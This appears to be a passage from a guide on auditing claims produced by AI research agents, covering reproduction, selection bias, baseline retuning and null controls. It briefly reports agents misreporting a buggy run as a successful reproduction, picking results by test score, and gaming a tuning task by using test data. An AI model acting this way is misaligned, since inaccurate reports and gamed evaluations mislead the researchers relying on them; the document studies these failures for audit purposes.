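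In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. The most common outright mistake, made in 63 attempts, was rebuilding part of the method without checking it against any number in the paper. Agents ran the wrong experiment in 46 attempts and measured the wrong model or dataset in 38. In one case, the released script read the word "False" as true, which left on an option that should have been off. The agent diagnosed the bug but still reported the result as a successful reproduction. In successful attempts, agents more often ran the authors' own main script, and they disclosed any patches they made to it. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average, so lack of compute was rarely the problem.

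This step is still rarely fully automated outside benchmarks. According to the Stanford slides, reviewing numerical experiments by running them has not yet scaled. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a real deployment in which a checker agent and a verifier agent reviewed each of 74 figures and 59 tables, but people still compared every regenerated plot with the original. Ten papers with open issues went through a second round, and the organisers settled the remaining concerns with authors and reviewers.

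### When the auditor is at fault

Going back to the authors makes sense because a failed reproduction can have several causes. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of social-science results, sorts failures by where the error entered. The original authors may have left out data or described their code wrongly, or the reproducing system may have misread the method when extracting it from the paper, or extracted it correctly but not followed it. Any of these four errors could explain a low score, but only the first two count against the original work.

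The best protection is to reproduce a known result first. In one RECLAIM attempt, the agent reimplemented a paper's baseline and got 54.2%, where the paper reported 61.4%. It continued anyway and got 40.8% with the full method, against a target of 65.9%. The baseline gap had already shown that something was wrong with the setup, so the second gap was not evidence against the method. In the invented claim, an auditor who cannot get close to 63.0 with the old loss should find out why before drawing any conclusion about 66.0.

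Hardware and software can cause failures too. Another agent swapped one attention routine for another to suit its machine, and training produced invalid numbers because the two routines used opposite conventions to mark which positions the model may attend to. The agent found this by feeding both routines the same input and comparing their outputs, which is a quick test for any substitution. An auditor that shrinks an experiment to save resources can also reverse its conclusion, as the agents in ABE-Ralph's runs did.

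Sometimes a paper's claim is right even though its released code is wrong. One paper in RECLAIM specified a setting of 0.9, but the training script never passed it on and silently used 0.5. After an agent fixed this, five runs averaged 98.90, against the reported 98.89. The reported number seems sound, but anyone running the released code would have been using a different method from the one in the paper.

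For the 76 attempts that ran faithfully but did not reproduce the reported result, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate agent error from differences in random seeds and hardware, because no human reproduced the papers on the same machines. They also mention that the organisers of a mass reproduction of ICML 2026 papers re-verified every claimed falsification. A single failure often shows only that this auditor did not reproduce the result.

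### Why 66.0 comes back as 65.6

In the invented claim, three reruns of the new loss average 65.6, 0.4 points below the reported score. This gap can arise even if nothing went wrong, because scores vary from run to run and the agent reported its best run. Picking the best run selects partly for good luck, so the average of later reruns tends to be lower.

The size of the effect depends on how many runs had a realistic chance of scoring highest and how much their scores varied. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 equally good runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. If the standard deviation is 0.35 points, the expected excess is 0.4 points for 5 runs and 0.8 for 50. The agent ran 50 trials, but with different settings, and most probably had no realistic chance of scoring highest. A gap of 0.4 points is about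 what one would expect from the best of five similarly good runs.

The gap could also arise without any selection. With the same spread, one ordinary run would beat the average of three others by at least 0.4 points about one time in six. The auditor can't tell which happened from the gap alone, and so has to check the logs of the 50 trials to see how the agent chose the winner.

Choosing by test score is the worst case, because it also rewards luck on those particular test images. Luo and colleagues tested whether the two research agents do this. They took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%, and picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49.0%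 of the time, up from zero. Choosing by validation score would reduce the excess but not remove it, since a run can also be lucky in training.

Whatever the cause, 65.6 is the better estimate to use, a gain of 2.6 points over the reported 63.0. The 63.0 may also be slightly inflated by luck because it is the best of 5 trials, so the target includes three new runs of the old loss as well.

### What a matching number leaves untested

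A rerun repeats the agent's choices, so leaked test images or a faulty scoring script will distort the score in the same way. FabScore verified 97.9% of the numerical claims in 30 FARS papers, which is good evidence that the numbers match the work behind them. This result does not show that the comparisons were fair, and the uneven tuning in the invented claim would remain however many times the experiment was rerun.

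## Retuning the baselines under a common protocol

To correct for the uneven tuning, the auditor has to put as much effort into tuning the old loss as the agent put into tuning the new one. Both losses need a common protocol, because a different network or different image cropping could produce a gain just as easily as extra tuning. Musgrave and colleagues developed a procedure in 2020 that suits the invented claim well, since they were also comparing training losses for image retrieval.

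### The metric-learning study

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have embeddings that are close together. Two classic losses for this task date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls pairs of images from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss takes three images and requires the first to be closer, by a set margin, to an image from its own class than to one from another class. Later papers often claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

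Some of the improvement came from the choice of network. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, and these networks differ in accuracy before any metric learning begins. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, the nearest image was of the right species 41.1% of the time with GoogleNet, 48.7% with ResNet50 and 51.1% with BN-Inception. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 for its own method but compared it with other methods' GoogleNet results.

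Other differences were visible only in the code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping training images, but the official code for some used a more elaborate one that helps prevent overfitting. In the code for a 2019 paper, but not in the paper itself, the researchers noted that freezing the network's batch-normalisation parameters added 2 points on CUB200.

The baselines were also weak. Most researchers copied old scores for the contrastive and triplet losses instead of running those baselines themselves, and some of these scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss used half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, which would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. The tuning on test images was a further problem.

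Musgrave and colleagues fixed most of the setup and searched only over the settings that belong to each loss.

| Choice | What they did |
|---|---|
| Network | BN-Inception trained on ImageNet, embeddings of 128 numbers, batch normalisation frozen |
| Training | Batches of 32 images, the same cropping, the same optimiser and learning rate for the network |
| Tuned for each loss | Settings such as the margin, and the learning rate of any weights inside the loss |
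| Search | 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next settings |
| Scoring each round | Four-fold cross-validation on the first half of the classes |
| Final measurement | Ten training runs with the best settings, scored on the other half of the classes |

For four-fold cross-validation, the researchers split the training classes into four parts and used each part once for validation while training on the other three. The validation images, like the test images, therefore always showed classes that the network had not trained on. Fifty rounds of four training runs come to 200 runs for one loss on one dataset, before the final ten runs.

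The tuning metric was mean average precision at R (MAP@R), where R is the number of images in the collection in the same class as the query. Among the R images nearest the query, a correct image at position i scores P(i), the share of the first i images that are correct, and a wrong image scores zero.

MAP@R = (1/R) × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(R)]

With R = 10, a model scores 10% if only the first image it retrieves is correct, 20% if only the first two are correct, and 12% if only the first and tenth are correct. Recall@1 is 100% in all three cases.

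The researchers also reported Recall@1 to make comparison with older papers easier. The table shows it, in percent, for eight of the 14 methods they ran. Cars196 contains photographs of cars, and SOP contains photographs of products sold online.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
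| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

No newer loss beat the 2006 contrastive loss on CUB200. The best newer loss beat it by 3.7 points on Cars196 and 3.1 points on SOP. Both gains are well outside the confidence intervals, so the field had made some progress, but each is a relative improvement of less than 5%.

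### How much extra tuning is worth

An auditor can estimate the value of a larger tuning budget before training anything. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the best score that a search of a given size should be expected to find. Suppose the search draws its configurations independently at random, and V is the score of one trial. The best of n trials is no higher than v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n fall below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. The expected best is the sum over all possible scores:

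E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The probabilities come from the logs of a finished search. With 50 logged trials and n = 5, for example, the top score gets a weight of 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, which is the chance that a search of five trials would have found it. Schaeffer and colleagues used a resampling version of this calculation to compare min-p with older sampling rules on equal numbers of settings.

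Now suppose that the two losses are equally good, and that scores in the invented claim are roughly normally distributed across configurations, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Trials for the baseline | Expected best, in points above the average configuration | Shortfall against 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.00 |

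Even if the two losses were equally good, the agent's use of 50 trials for one and 5 for the other would thus yield a gain of about 1.1 points. A little of this gain is luck that fresh runs would remove. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 points, it makes up about an eighth of the variance across trials, and fresh runs would leave a gain of about 0.95 points. The gain from extra trials is proportional to the standard deviation of scores across trials, so uneven tuning could explain the whole 3.0-point gain only if that standard deviation were about 2.8 points.

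A larger tuning budget can also change which method wins. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network to classify film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, but the network did with more. If a paper reported only the winner, whether its conclusion held for readers would depend on how much tuning they could do.

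The formula assumes random search, but a research agent may look at each result before choosing its next configuration, which makes its trials dependent. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is also biased. It tends to be too low because it can count the same trial more than once. For normally distributed scores, using five trials to estimate the best of five gives an average of 0.90 standard deviations above the mean, when the true value is 1.16. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An auditor can mostly avoid this bias by scaling the larger search down. Using 50 trials to estimate the best of 5 reduces the bias to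 less than 0.03 standard deviations.

### Retuning more recent claims

Undertuned baselines remained common after 2020. Many papers have claimed that their optimisers, the rules that update a model's parameters at each step, train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the long-standing standard. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced much of the claimed speedup to a baseline that several of the papers shared, AdamW with settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

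Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by coordinate descent. For each optimiser they started close to its inventors' settings, tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no single change helped. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW tuned this way, and the lead shrank as models grew. The inventors of Soap, one of the alternatives, had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was the published claim closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

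In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested methods for improving language models' mathematics. They standardised how the finished models were tested and did no new training. For each model they tuned temperature and top-p, which control the randomness in choosing the next word, because temperature alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. They also used the same hardware, software and answer-checking for every model, and ran the smaller tests ten times.

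One of these tests, AIME'24, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The baseline, a small model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7%. Three Open-RS models, trained from it by reinforcement learning, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with standard deviations between 4.6 and 7.7. The paper that introduced them had reported strong gains, but none of the three differed significantly from the baseline. DeepScaleR, made from the same baseline, reached 37.0% and also improved on other tests. Gains from supervised training on worked solutions also mostly held up.

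Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether the training methods would do better with more tuning. A poor result for Open-RS may reflect its particular training runs as much as the method.

### Which baselines to retune

The auditor has to retune the baseline that the claim names, but a stronger one may be available. Zhang and colleagues noticed that research agents tend to compare against older methods. Such comparisons can miss strong alternatives. In the metric-learning results, for example, CosFace and ArcFace came first on Cars196 and SOP, but papers on image retrieval had consistently left them out. Both were designed for face recognition, though nothing about them is specific to faces.

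The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the base version scored 64.3%. Oat-Zero, which other researchers made by training the base version with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4%, a gain of 15.1 points. The instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the base version, but someone who wanted a good mathematics model was better off using the instruction-tuned version, which the developers had already released.

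In the invented example, the auditor could retune both the old loss that the agent used and the loss with the best reported results on the same dataset. If the agent claims only that the new loss beats the old one, comparing the new loss with the best reported one cannot refute that claim, but it shows whether the gain matters.

### Why a search may miss the best settings

Running many trials helps little if the search space excludes the best settings. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) demonstrated this in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, using MovieLens 10M, a dataset of film ratings. The baseline was matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The metric was the typical size of the prediction error, so lower is better.

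| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as other researchers had reported it | 0.8197 |
| Best newer method from five years of papers | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, set up by Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| The same, with additions known for about a decade | 0.7485 |

The papers with the poor baseline scores had followed good practice, including a reasonable search over settings. Rendle and colleagues suspect that such searches often leave out values that someone experienced with the method would try, or ignore choices that seem too trivial to report, such as shuffling the training data or when to stop training. For another version of matrix factorisation, knowing which values to try mattered more than the number of trials. They searched only eight combinations of learning rate and regularisation, picked because similar values had worked in an earlier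 film-rating competition, and reached 0.7720, where two earlier papers had reported 0.8256 and 0.803 for essentially the same method.

Statistical significance doesn't rule out a badly configured baseline, which can produce nearly the same poor score every time. One paper reported a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline.

Wen and colleagues describe a similar case involving Sophia, an alternative to AdamW. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW works best with a much lower learning rate when shuffling is incomplete. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

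An auditor that isn't an expert can still reduce these risks by collecting the settings behind the baseline's best published results and including them in the search. It can also extend the search range if the best value found lies at the edge. For instance, a search over triplet margins between 0.5 and 2 would probably select 0.5, which suggests that smaller values are worth trying.

### Equal trials or equal compute

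In the invented claim, both losses take 2 H100-hours per run, so giving each 50 trials also gives them equal compute. But training times often differ between methods. If a new method takes three times as long to train as the baseline, it gets three times the compute when both have the same number of trials. If both have the same compute instead, the baseline gets three times as many trials. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, so the auditor should state which one it made.

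Giving each method the same number of trials can be unfair even when every run uses the same amount of compute. Dodge and colleagues point out that methods have different search spaces, so 50 trials may cover one hyperparameter thoroughly but barely cover six. Years of experience have also narrowed the search ranges of older methods to sensible values, and nobody can convert that experience into a number of trials. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimiser until the search stopped finding improvements. This works well for comparing how good the methods can be, but it makes the total compute hard to predict.

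A conclusion can hold despite unequal budgets when the method with the smaller budget wins, because giving it more trials will not reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, as in the invented claim, either the method or the budget could be responsible. The same reasoning lets an auditor stop early. If the old loss matched the new one after 20 trials, the remaining 30 could not make the claim true.

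The auditor also has to avoid undertuning the new method. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods they beat might improve with more careful tuning. An auditor that spent 500 trials tuning the old loss, then declared the new one worthless without tuning it as carefully, would be making the same kind of unequal comparison as the agent.

### How a frozen setting can favour one side

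A common protocol fixes the same settings for every method, but the best value of a setting may differ between methods. FastAP was among the weakest losses in the metric-learning study, where every batch had 32 images. When Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 experiments with batches of 256, most results stayed about the same, but FastAP improved to match the other losses. FastAP ranks the images within each batch, so it probably needs a large batch to learn from.

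Comparisons of optimisers have the same problem with weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Researchers commonly fix it at one value for every optimiser they compare. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW does best at about 0.1, Lion at about 0.6 and Kron at about 0.5. Fixing it at 0.1 for all three would therefore favour AdamW, even though it would look neutral.

Two careful protocols can disagree about which optimiser is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, a refined version of AdamW, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse the same year. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 0.1 million tokens (word fragments) per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. If Wen and colleagues are right, the ranking of the two optimisers depends on batch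 size.

For an audit, it seems reasonable to tune any setting that interacts directly with the claimed cause of the gain and to freeze the rest. If this takes too much compute, the auditor can repeat the final comparison at a second value of the frozen setting. In the invented claim, batch size is the obvious setting to vary. The source of the frozen values also matters, because the agent's own values probably suit its new loss, while values from the older literature probably suit the old one.

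The data splits are also part of the protocol, and correcting them can worsen every method's score. In a benchmark for predicting how forests store carbon, the original researchers had used the test set to choose which version of the model to keep. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead set aside part of the training data to make this choice, and the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. A retuned baseline should therefore be compared with the new method's score on the same splits, never with its published score.

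### Looking up baseline scores first

Before retuning, the auditor can check whether anyone has already achieved a better score with the baseline. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* shows that software can collect such records. By 15 October 2026, the leaderboard covered 27,723 results from 885 papers. A language model screens each paper, identifies its datasets, finds the relevant tables and copies the scores. On ten papers checked by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system found only 63.9% of the results it should have found.

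A paper with many baselines has many chances to include an outdated score, so the finding that 67.1% of papers had at least one may make the problem seem worse than it is. Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly below a score already published for the same method. But the differences were often large. In 38.5% of the cases examined, using the better score would have moved the baseline at least halfway to the best known result for that dataset.

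These comparisons are rough. The leaderboard matches methods by name, and two papers may use the same name for methods that differ in detail. When neither paper reports a standard deviation, any difference counts as significant. A better published score is therefore a reason to retune the baseline. If somebody had published 64.5 for the old loss on the same dataset, the auditor would know before spending any compute that 63.0 was suspicious. Finding no better score is only weak evidence that the baseline was well tuned, because the system misses a third of results.

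### How far agents can do the retuning

Software for searching over settings has existed for many years, but somebody has to specify the search space. Agents can now do much of that work. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), by Huai, Fan and colleagues, tests how well agents tune real research code. An agent gets a working configuration for each of 30 projects and five attempts to improve it, and sees the scores and logs after each attempt. To save compute, each attempt uses about 10% of the original training budget.

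| Tuner | Tasks on which the last attempt beat the starting configuration |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% |
| Random search | 48.9% |
| BOHB variant, a conventional tuning method | 45.6% |
| TPE, another conventional method | 40.0% |

The comparison puts random search at a disadvantage, because only the last attempt counts and the fifth random configuration is no more likely to be good than the first. Five attempts are also few for the other conventional methods. An auditor would allow more attempts and keep the best one, so all these rates probably understate what an auditor could achieve. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at or below its starting score on 7 of 30 tasks, and it did no better when Huai and colleagues gave it the full training budget. On average it closed a little under half of the gap between the starting score and the published one. An auditor relying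 on such an agent could easily leave a baseline undertuned.

Agents also seem to tune too little unless told to. AIDE is an agent that writes and improves machine-learning code. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), explicit instructions about tuning raised AIDE's scores in 7 of 9 competitions, mostly those where it had been doing badly. The instructions to an auditing agent should therefore specify the number of trials and the ranges to cover.

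The closest thing to automatic baseline retuning is a control experiment by Zhong and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code for published scientific models and 12 hours on eight H200 chips to try to improve them. On six benchmarks they also ran the control, in which the agent had the same budget but could change only hyperparameters. The table shows the relative improvement over the researchers' reproduction of the published model.

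| Benchmark | Any change allowed, mean of four runs | Hyperparameters only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% |

On the first three benchmarks, tuning the existing model achieved 40% to 47% of the improvement that the agent got when it wasn't limited to tuning. On the other three, tuning achieved about a tenth, so most of those gains would remain if the baseline were retuned. On Mars-Bench, for example, the agent had replaced the object detector with a better one. An audit could use this experiment almost unchanged, with one agent proposing a new method and another tuning the old one for the same length of time.

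The setup also kept the test data in a separate environment that the tuning agent could not reach. In a pilot study without this separation, the researchers found serious gaming on 5 of 12 tasks, including the use of test data to choose settings. An auditor's tuning agent could do the same and make the baseline look too strong.

People still did much of the preparation. Zhong and colleagues put substantial effort into reproducing each baseline, and two reviewers checked every one. None of these systems takes a claimed improvement, identifies which baseline to retune, retunes it and reports how much of the gain remains.

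### The invented claim after retuning

The auditor holds the network, image size, cropping and batch size fixed, and sets aside some of the training classes for validation. The auditor then uses the logged validation scores from the agent's 50 trials of the new loss to choose the best configuration again, and gets the same one that the agent reported. Its score therefore stays at 65.6, the average of the three reruns.

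The auditor runs 45 more trials with the old loss, bringing its total to 50. The additional trials use 90 H100-hours. The auditor again chooses the best configuration by validation score and trains it three times with new random seeds. The average score on the test images is 64.1, up from the 63.0 the agent reported and close to what the formula predicts for a spread of 1 point.

The gain is now 1.5 points, half of the 3 points the agent claimed. Reporting the best single run accounted for 0.4 points of the difference, and uneven tuning accounted for the other 1.1. The remaining gain may still come from something other than the new loss function, since the agent could have changed something else in the code when it added the function.

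## Adding trivial baselines and null controls

In the invented claim, the new loss still leads the old one by 1.5 points after retuning. A trivial baseline would show whether the task needs the method, and a null control would show whether the loss causes the gain.

A method can pass a null control and still fail to beat a trivial baseline. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) shuffled the past values given to FEDformer, a forecasting model. Its error on hourly readings from electricity transformers rose by 73%, so the model was clearly using the order of the values. But on the unshuffled data, a model with a single linear layer forecast at least as well as FEDformer.

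### Simple methods against neural recommenders

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, went through four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that used deep learning to choose a short list of items for each user. They found 18, and could rerun 7 with working code and at least one original dataset. They kept each paper's own data, splits and metrics, and added several simple methods:

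- Recommending the most popular items to everyone.
- Nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items similar to those a user already likes, or items that similar users like.
- Random walks, which go from a user to an item, on to another user of that item, and then to one of that user's other items.

An automatic search tried 35 configurations of each tunable method. For the neural methods, the researchers instead used the settings that the original papers had reported as best for the same data. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the best simple method, but did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

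In 2021, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues extended this work to six conference series and increased the search to 50 configurations. Nearest neighbours and other long-known simple approaches beat 8 of the 12 neural methods they could rerun. Adding linear models and matrix factorisation raised the count to 11, so an auditor who had stopped at the simplest methods would have accepted three more claims.

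The table shows some results from the 2019 study. The score is the share of test cases in which the held-out item appeared among the top five recommendations.

| Dataset | Neural method | Most popular items | Best neighbour or random-walk method | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | CMN, 68.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% | not reported |
| Epinions | CMN, 42.0% | 54.3% | 38.2% | not reported |
| MovieLens 1M | NeuMF, 54.9% | 30.4% | 49.2% | 55.9% |

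On Epinions, CMN beat every simple personalised method, but recommending the same popular items to everyone worked even better. A few items account for much of the activity in this dataset, and CMN recommended more popular items than the simple personalised methods did, which may be why it beat them. The original paper did not include the popularity baseline.

A surprisingly large lead over simple methods can also point to a problem with the data. A method called DELF did far better than all the baselines on a dataset of music purchases. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that more than half of the test items had never appeared in the training data, and that DELF tended to rank these items at the top even though it could not have learned anything about them. When they left these items out, DELF did worse than the linear and matrix-factorisation baselines.

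Simple methods usually take little time to run. NeuMF took four hours to train on MovieLens 1M, while EASE-R, a linear model that was more accurate, took about 12 seconds on the same machine.

### Forecasting with a single linear layer

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, became popular for long-range forecasting around 2020. The papers compared them with older methods that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in, so errors build up. The transformers mostly forecast the whole period at once. Zeng, Chen and colleagues suspected that this difference explained much of the gain, and tested it with the simplest model that also forecasts everything at once:

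X̂ = W X

X holds the last L values of a series, X̂ holds the forecasts for the next T values, and W is a T × L matrix of learned weights, so each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. The comparison also included a baseline that repeats the last value. The table shows the mean squared error when forecasting 96 steps ahead, where lower is better. FEDformer was generally the strongest transformer.

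| Dataset | Repeat the last value | Linear model | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Electricity use | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Electricity transformers, hourly | 1.295 | 0.375 | 0.376 |

Repeating the last value beat every transformer at forecasting exchange rates but did very badly on electricity use, which has strong daily cycles. An auditor who ran only that baseline on the electricity data would have concluded that the transformers were doing very well.

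The comparison was not entirely equal, because the linear models used the last 336 values and the transformers only 96. Zeng, Chen and colleagues chose these lengths because the transformers generally did not improve with more history. In another experiment, where the linear model also received 96 values, it still beat FEDformer on exchange rates (0.084 against 0.148) but did worse on the hourly data from electrical transformers (0.400 against 0.376).

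Later transformers did better. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) introduced PatchTST, which takes short segments of a series as input instead of single values, and generally beat one of the linear models, especially on large datasets. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models learn regular cycles well but do poorly on signals that have none. But according to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), a later linear model called FITS matches PatchTST with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. Linear models again had the lowest test errors in the temperature forecasting comparison in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025). The 2022 linear-model result therefore showed that the papers had not established a need for transformers, but left open whether better transformers could help.

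### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can turn individual genes up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes responds. Developers of several deep-learning models, some pretrained on data from millions of cells, have claimed that their models can predict these responses. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

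For pairs of genes, they used an additive baseline. If y₀ is a gene's normal activity, and y_A and y_B are its activity after a change to gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for changing both is:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

The additive baseline uses no data on pairs. The researchers trained the deep models on 100 single changes and 62 pairs, then tested them on 62 other pairs. Across five random splits, all the deep models had substantially higher errors than the additive baseline. The additive formula cannot predict interactions, where two changes together have an unexpected effect, so the researchers tested these separately. None of the deep models identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. For single genes absent from the training data, no deep model consistently beat a baseline that predicts the average response across the training data.

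Some of the original papers included simple baselines, but these were weak. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven models and compared it with a baseline that predicts no change. Another model's developers used a linear baseline that, according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. Beating such a baseline shows only that the model predicts some of the response, which the training average also does.

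They also ran a form of null control, using a linear model to compare the numerical descriptions of genes that two models had learned in pretraining with random ones. They concluded that this pretraining helped only a little. Pretraining on data from other experiments that altered genes helped more.

To avoid running the models badly, the researchers asked the original developers to review their code. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple baseline that beat the leading deep-learning models. In more recent benchmarks, the pretrained models do better on some metrics, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". An auditor should therefore choose the metric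 based on what the predictions are for.

### Removing the ingredient that gets the credit

Some forecasting systems pass numerical data through a language model pretrained on text. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these systems in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They made three versions of each, changing only the language model. One version removed it, and the other two replaced it with a single small network layer or block.

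Across 13 datasets and two error measures, one of the three versions without the language model had the lowest error in 26 of 26 cases for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts overstate how much removal helped, because one of those three would have the lowest error in about 19.5 of 26 cases even if they and the original were all equally good. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. That still counts against the original claim, because the language model made the systems need far more compute.

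The choice of control can change the conclusion. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared a pretrained language model with two controls: an identical network with random weights, and no language model at all. In one of the two designs tested, the pretrained model beat random weights in all 17 tests. But random weights did worse than no language model in all 17, presumably because an untrained network garbles the data passing through it. The pretrained model beat having no language model in only 12 of the 17. An auditor who used only the random-weights control would have overestimated how much the language model contributed.

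A control should change only the component being tested. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that removing the language model while changing the preprocessing or tuning budget tests a different system.

### Measuring a model that has not changed

Another null control is to leave out the change being tested and check whether the evaluation still shows an improvement. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. To measure whether training makes new problems solvable, researchers in this area often count the problems that the model failed on every attempt before training and solved at least once afterwards.

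The researchers evaluated an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, twice on competition mathematics, with 128 attempts per problem each time. By this rule, 7 of the 25 problems it never solved in the first evaluation counted as newly solvable in the second, where it solved each of the 7 exactly once. This can easily happen by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first evaluation and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second.

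Requiring two successes removes all seven cases, but it does not eliminate false gains. Every training run began with an evaluation of the unchanged model, so the study had eleven such evaluations, which form 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as newly solvable. One form of self-training had scored 4.8%, which is no better than leaving the model alone.

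Xu and colleagues instead pooled the eleven evaluations and tested statistically, for each problem, whether the trained model succeeded more often. The test detected no improvements in the unchanged model. To check that it could detect a real improvement, they trained the model on answers from a stronger model. Among 22 problems that the original model had rarely or never solved, this training improved 8 to 11 in each of three runs, while self-training improved 0 to 2.

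Pooling the evaluations required no extra experiments here, but a smaller study might have too few evaluations to pool. With only four evaluations of the unchanged model, estimates of the false rate under the two-success rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

The same idea would have exposed the uneven tuning in the invented claim. The auditor could enter the old loss twice under different names, give one copy 50 trials and the other 5, and measure the gain under the agent's procedure. The gain would be about 1.1 points, by the earlier calculation.

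### Adding the suspected cause to the baseline

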